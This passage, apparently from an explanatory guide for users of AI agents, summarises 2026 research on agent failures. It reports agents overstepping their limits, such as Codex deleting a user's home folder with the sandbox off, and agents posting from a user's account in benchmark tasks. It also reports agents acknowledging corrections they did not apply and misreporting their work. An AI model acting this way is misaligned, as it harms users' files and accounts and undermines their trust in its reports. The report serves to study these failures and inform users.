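A good default can protect people who know none of this. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that Codex had deleted files unexpectedly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux said this mostly happened when users had granted full access and turned off the sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. The model would try to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then delete the home folder by mistake. Users who left the sandbox on were mostly protected from this mistake, whether or not they understood it.

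### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent that stayed within its instructions would rarely need to be stopped. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well current agents do this, using 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account, even if it also finds the right fix.

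The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. They left the forbidden actions technically possible to see what agents would do without enforced limits. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst.

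| Condition | Runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure, for example from a message or an old record | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't consult the user | 21.6% |

The comparison of malicious and ordinary pressure, which uses 87 matched pairs of tasks, suggests that a user who watches only for hackers will miss much of the overstepping. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a completed task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its limits.

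Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so an agent won't necessarily overstep in 19.2% of the jobs the bookkeeper gives it. *SNARE* (2026), another benchmark, found almost the same rate, 19.51%, in coding tasks, but it also generates scenarios meant to bring out this behaviour, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The 19.2% could also be too low, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task and may have missed others.

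Agents that asked first overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the level of effort and the type of task. But the agents may have asked more often when the limit was clearer. Asking would probably protect real users less than it protected the simulated user, who refused every proposal that went too far. The people in Yan's study approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

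It isn't clear how much the choice of product matters. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in the earlier tests by Qu and colleagues, products that ran freely overstepped substantially more than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. In the newer tests, the overall rates for the three kinds of software, including OpenHands, differed by less than two percentage points.

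Some newer models seem to check more carefully before acting. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) put agents in simulated companies where some requests were unauthorised. In more than 99% of runs, the agent checked something before acting, but the order of the checks mattered. OpenAI's Astra and Sol models looked up the company's policy before acting in 93% of runs. They did harm before they had enough evidence in 7.2% and 9.7% of the unauthorised cases, compared with 32.8% across all models. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves many harmful actions for enforced limits to block.

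### Changing a request midway

Users sometimes want to correct an agent rather than stop it completely. The bookkeeper might realise halfway through a job that she meant April's payments, not March's, and want the assistant to continue with the right month.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks such as shopping and finding routes. Partway through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks after an addition and 54% after a correction. Most successes came within about ten actions of the new message, so an agent that is still struggling long after that probably won't recover.

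In one failure, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. The agent could acknowledge the change and still leave the old starting point in the map's search form, which made its final answer wrong. Similarly, the bookkeeper's assistant might reply "Switching to April" while the bank feed is still filtered to March. She should check the filter, since the reply shows only that the assistant received her message.

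These results don't show how much harm the change of mind did. The comparison runs never received the new information, so some tasks may have been too hard for the models even with a complete request from the start. The models date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers delivered each message between two actions, so they didn't test whether a correction could reach an agent in the middle of a long command, which was the problem at the Mythic Society.

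A typed correction is usually worth trying for a small change early in a job. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, it is safer to stop it, check what it has already done, and start again with the full request.

### What users do after a failure

Users also try to learn from failures. Mittal and colleagues asked each of their 73 experienced users how they would respond, immediately and in the longer term, to five kinds of failure. About half of the 365 answers came from people who had experienced the failure in question.

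The most common long-term remedy, at 36% of proposals, was to change the agent's instructions. Others were to change its permissions or check its work by hand. Users tended to match the remedy to the problem, proposing permission changes when an agent had exceeded its authority and more checking when it had misreported what it did. But people who had experienced a failure tended to propose new instructions and checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose permission changes.

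Experienced users may have good reasons for this. Many of the failures in the study, such as flattery or needless expense, have little to do with permissions, and rewriting an instruction takes seconds. But the study didn't follow anyone to see whether their remedy worked. People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. That could mean they had learned to handle it, or that people with worse experiences had stopped using agents and so weren't in the sample.

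One participant's agent had changed far more than it should have. The participant compared the files with the saved version, threw away all the changes and made the intended fix by hand. Afterwards, they wrote explicit limits into the instructions and stopped trusting the agent's summaries of its work. They rated the failure as only slightly serious, which makes sense because the saved version was intact.

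The Mythic Society had no intact copy of the records it lost, so volunteers will have to photograph the inscriptions again where the stones still exist. The CyberSec Guru reports that the society is now spending 1.5 million rupees, roughly $18,000, on network storage and tape backups kept at another site.
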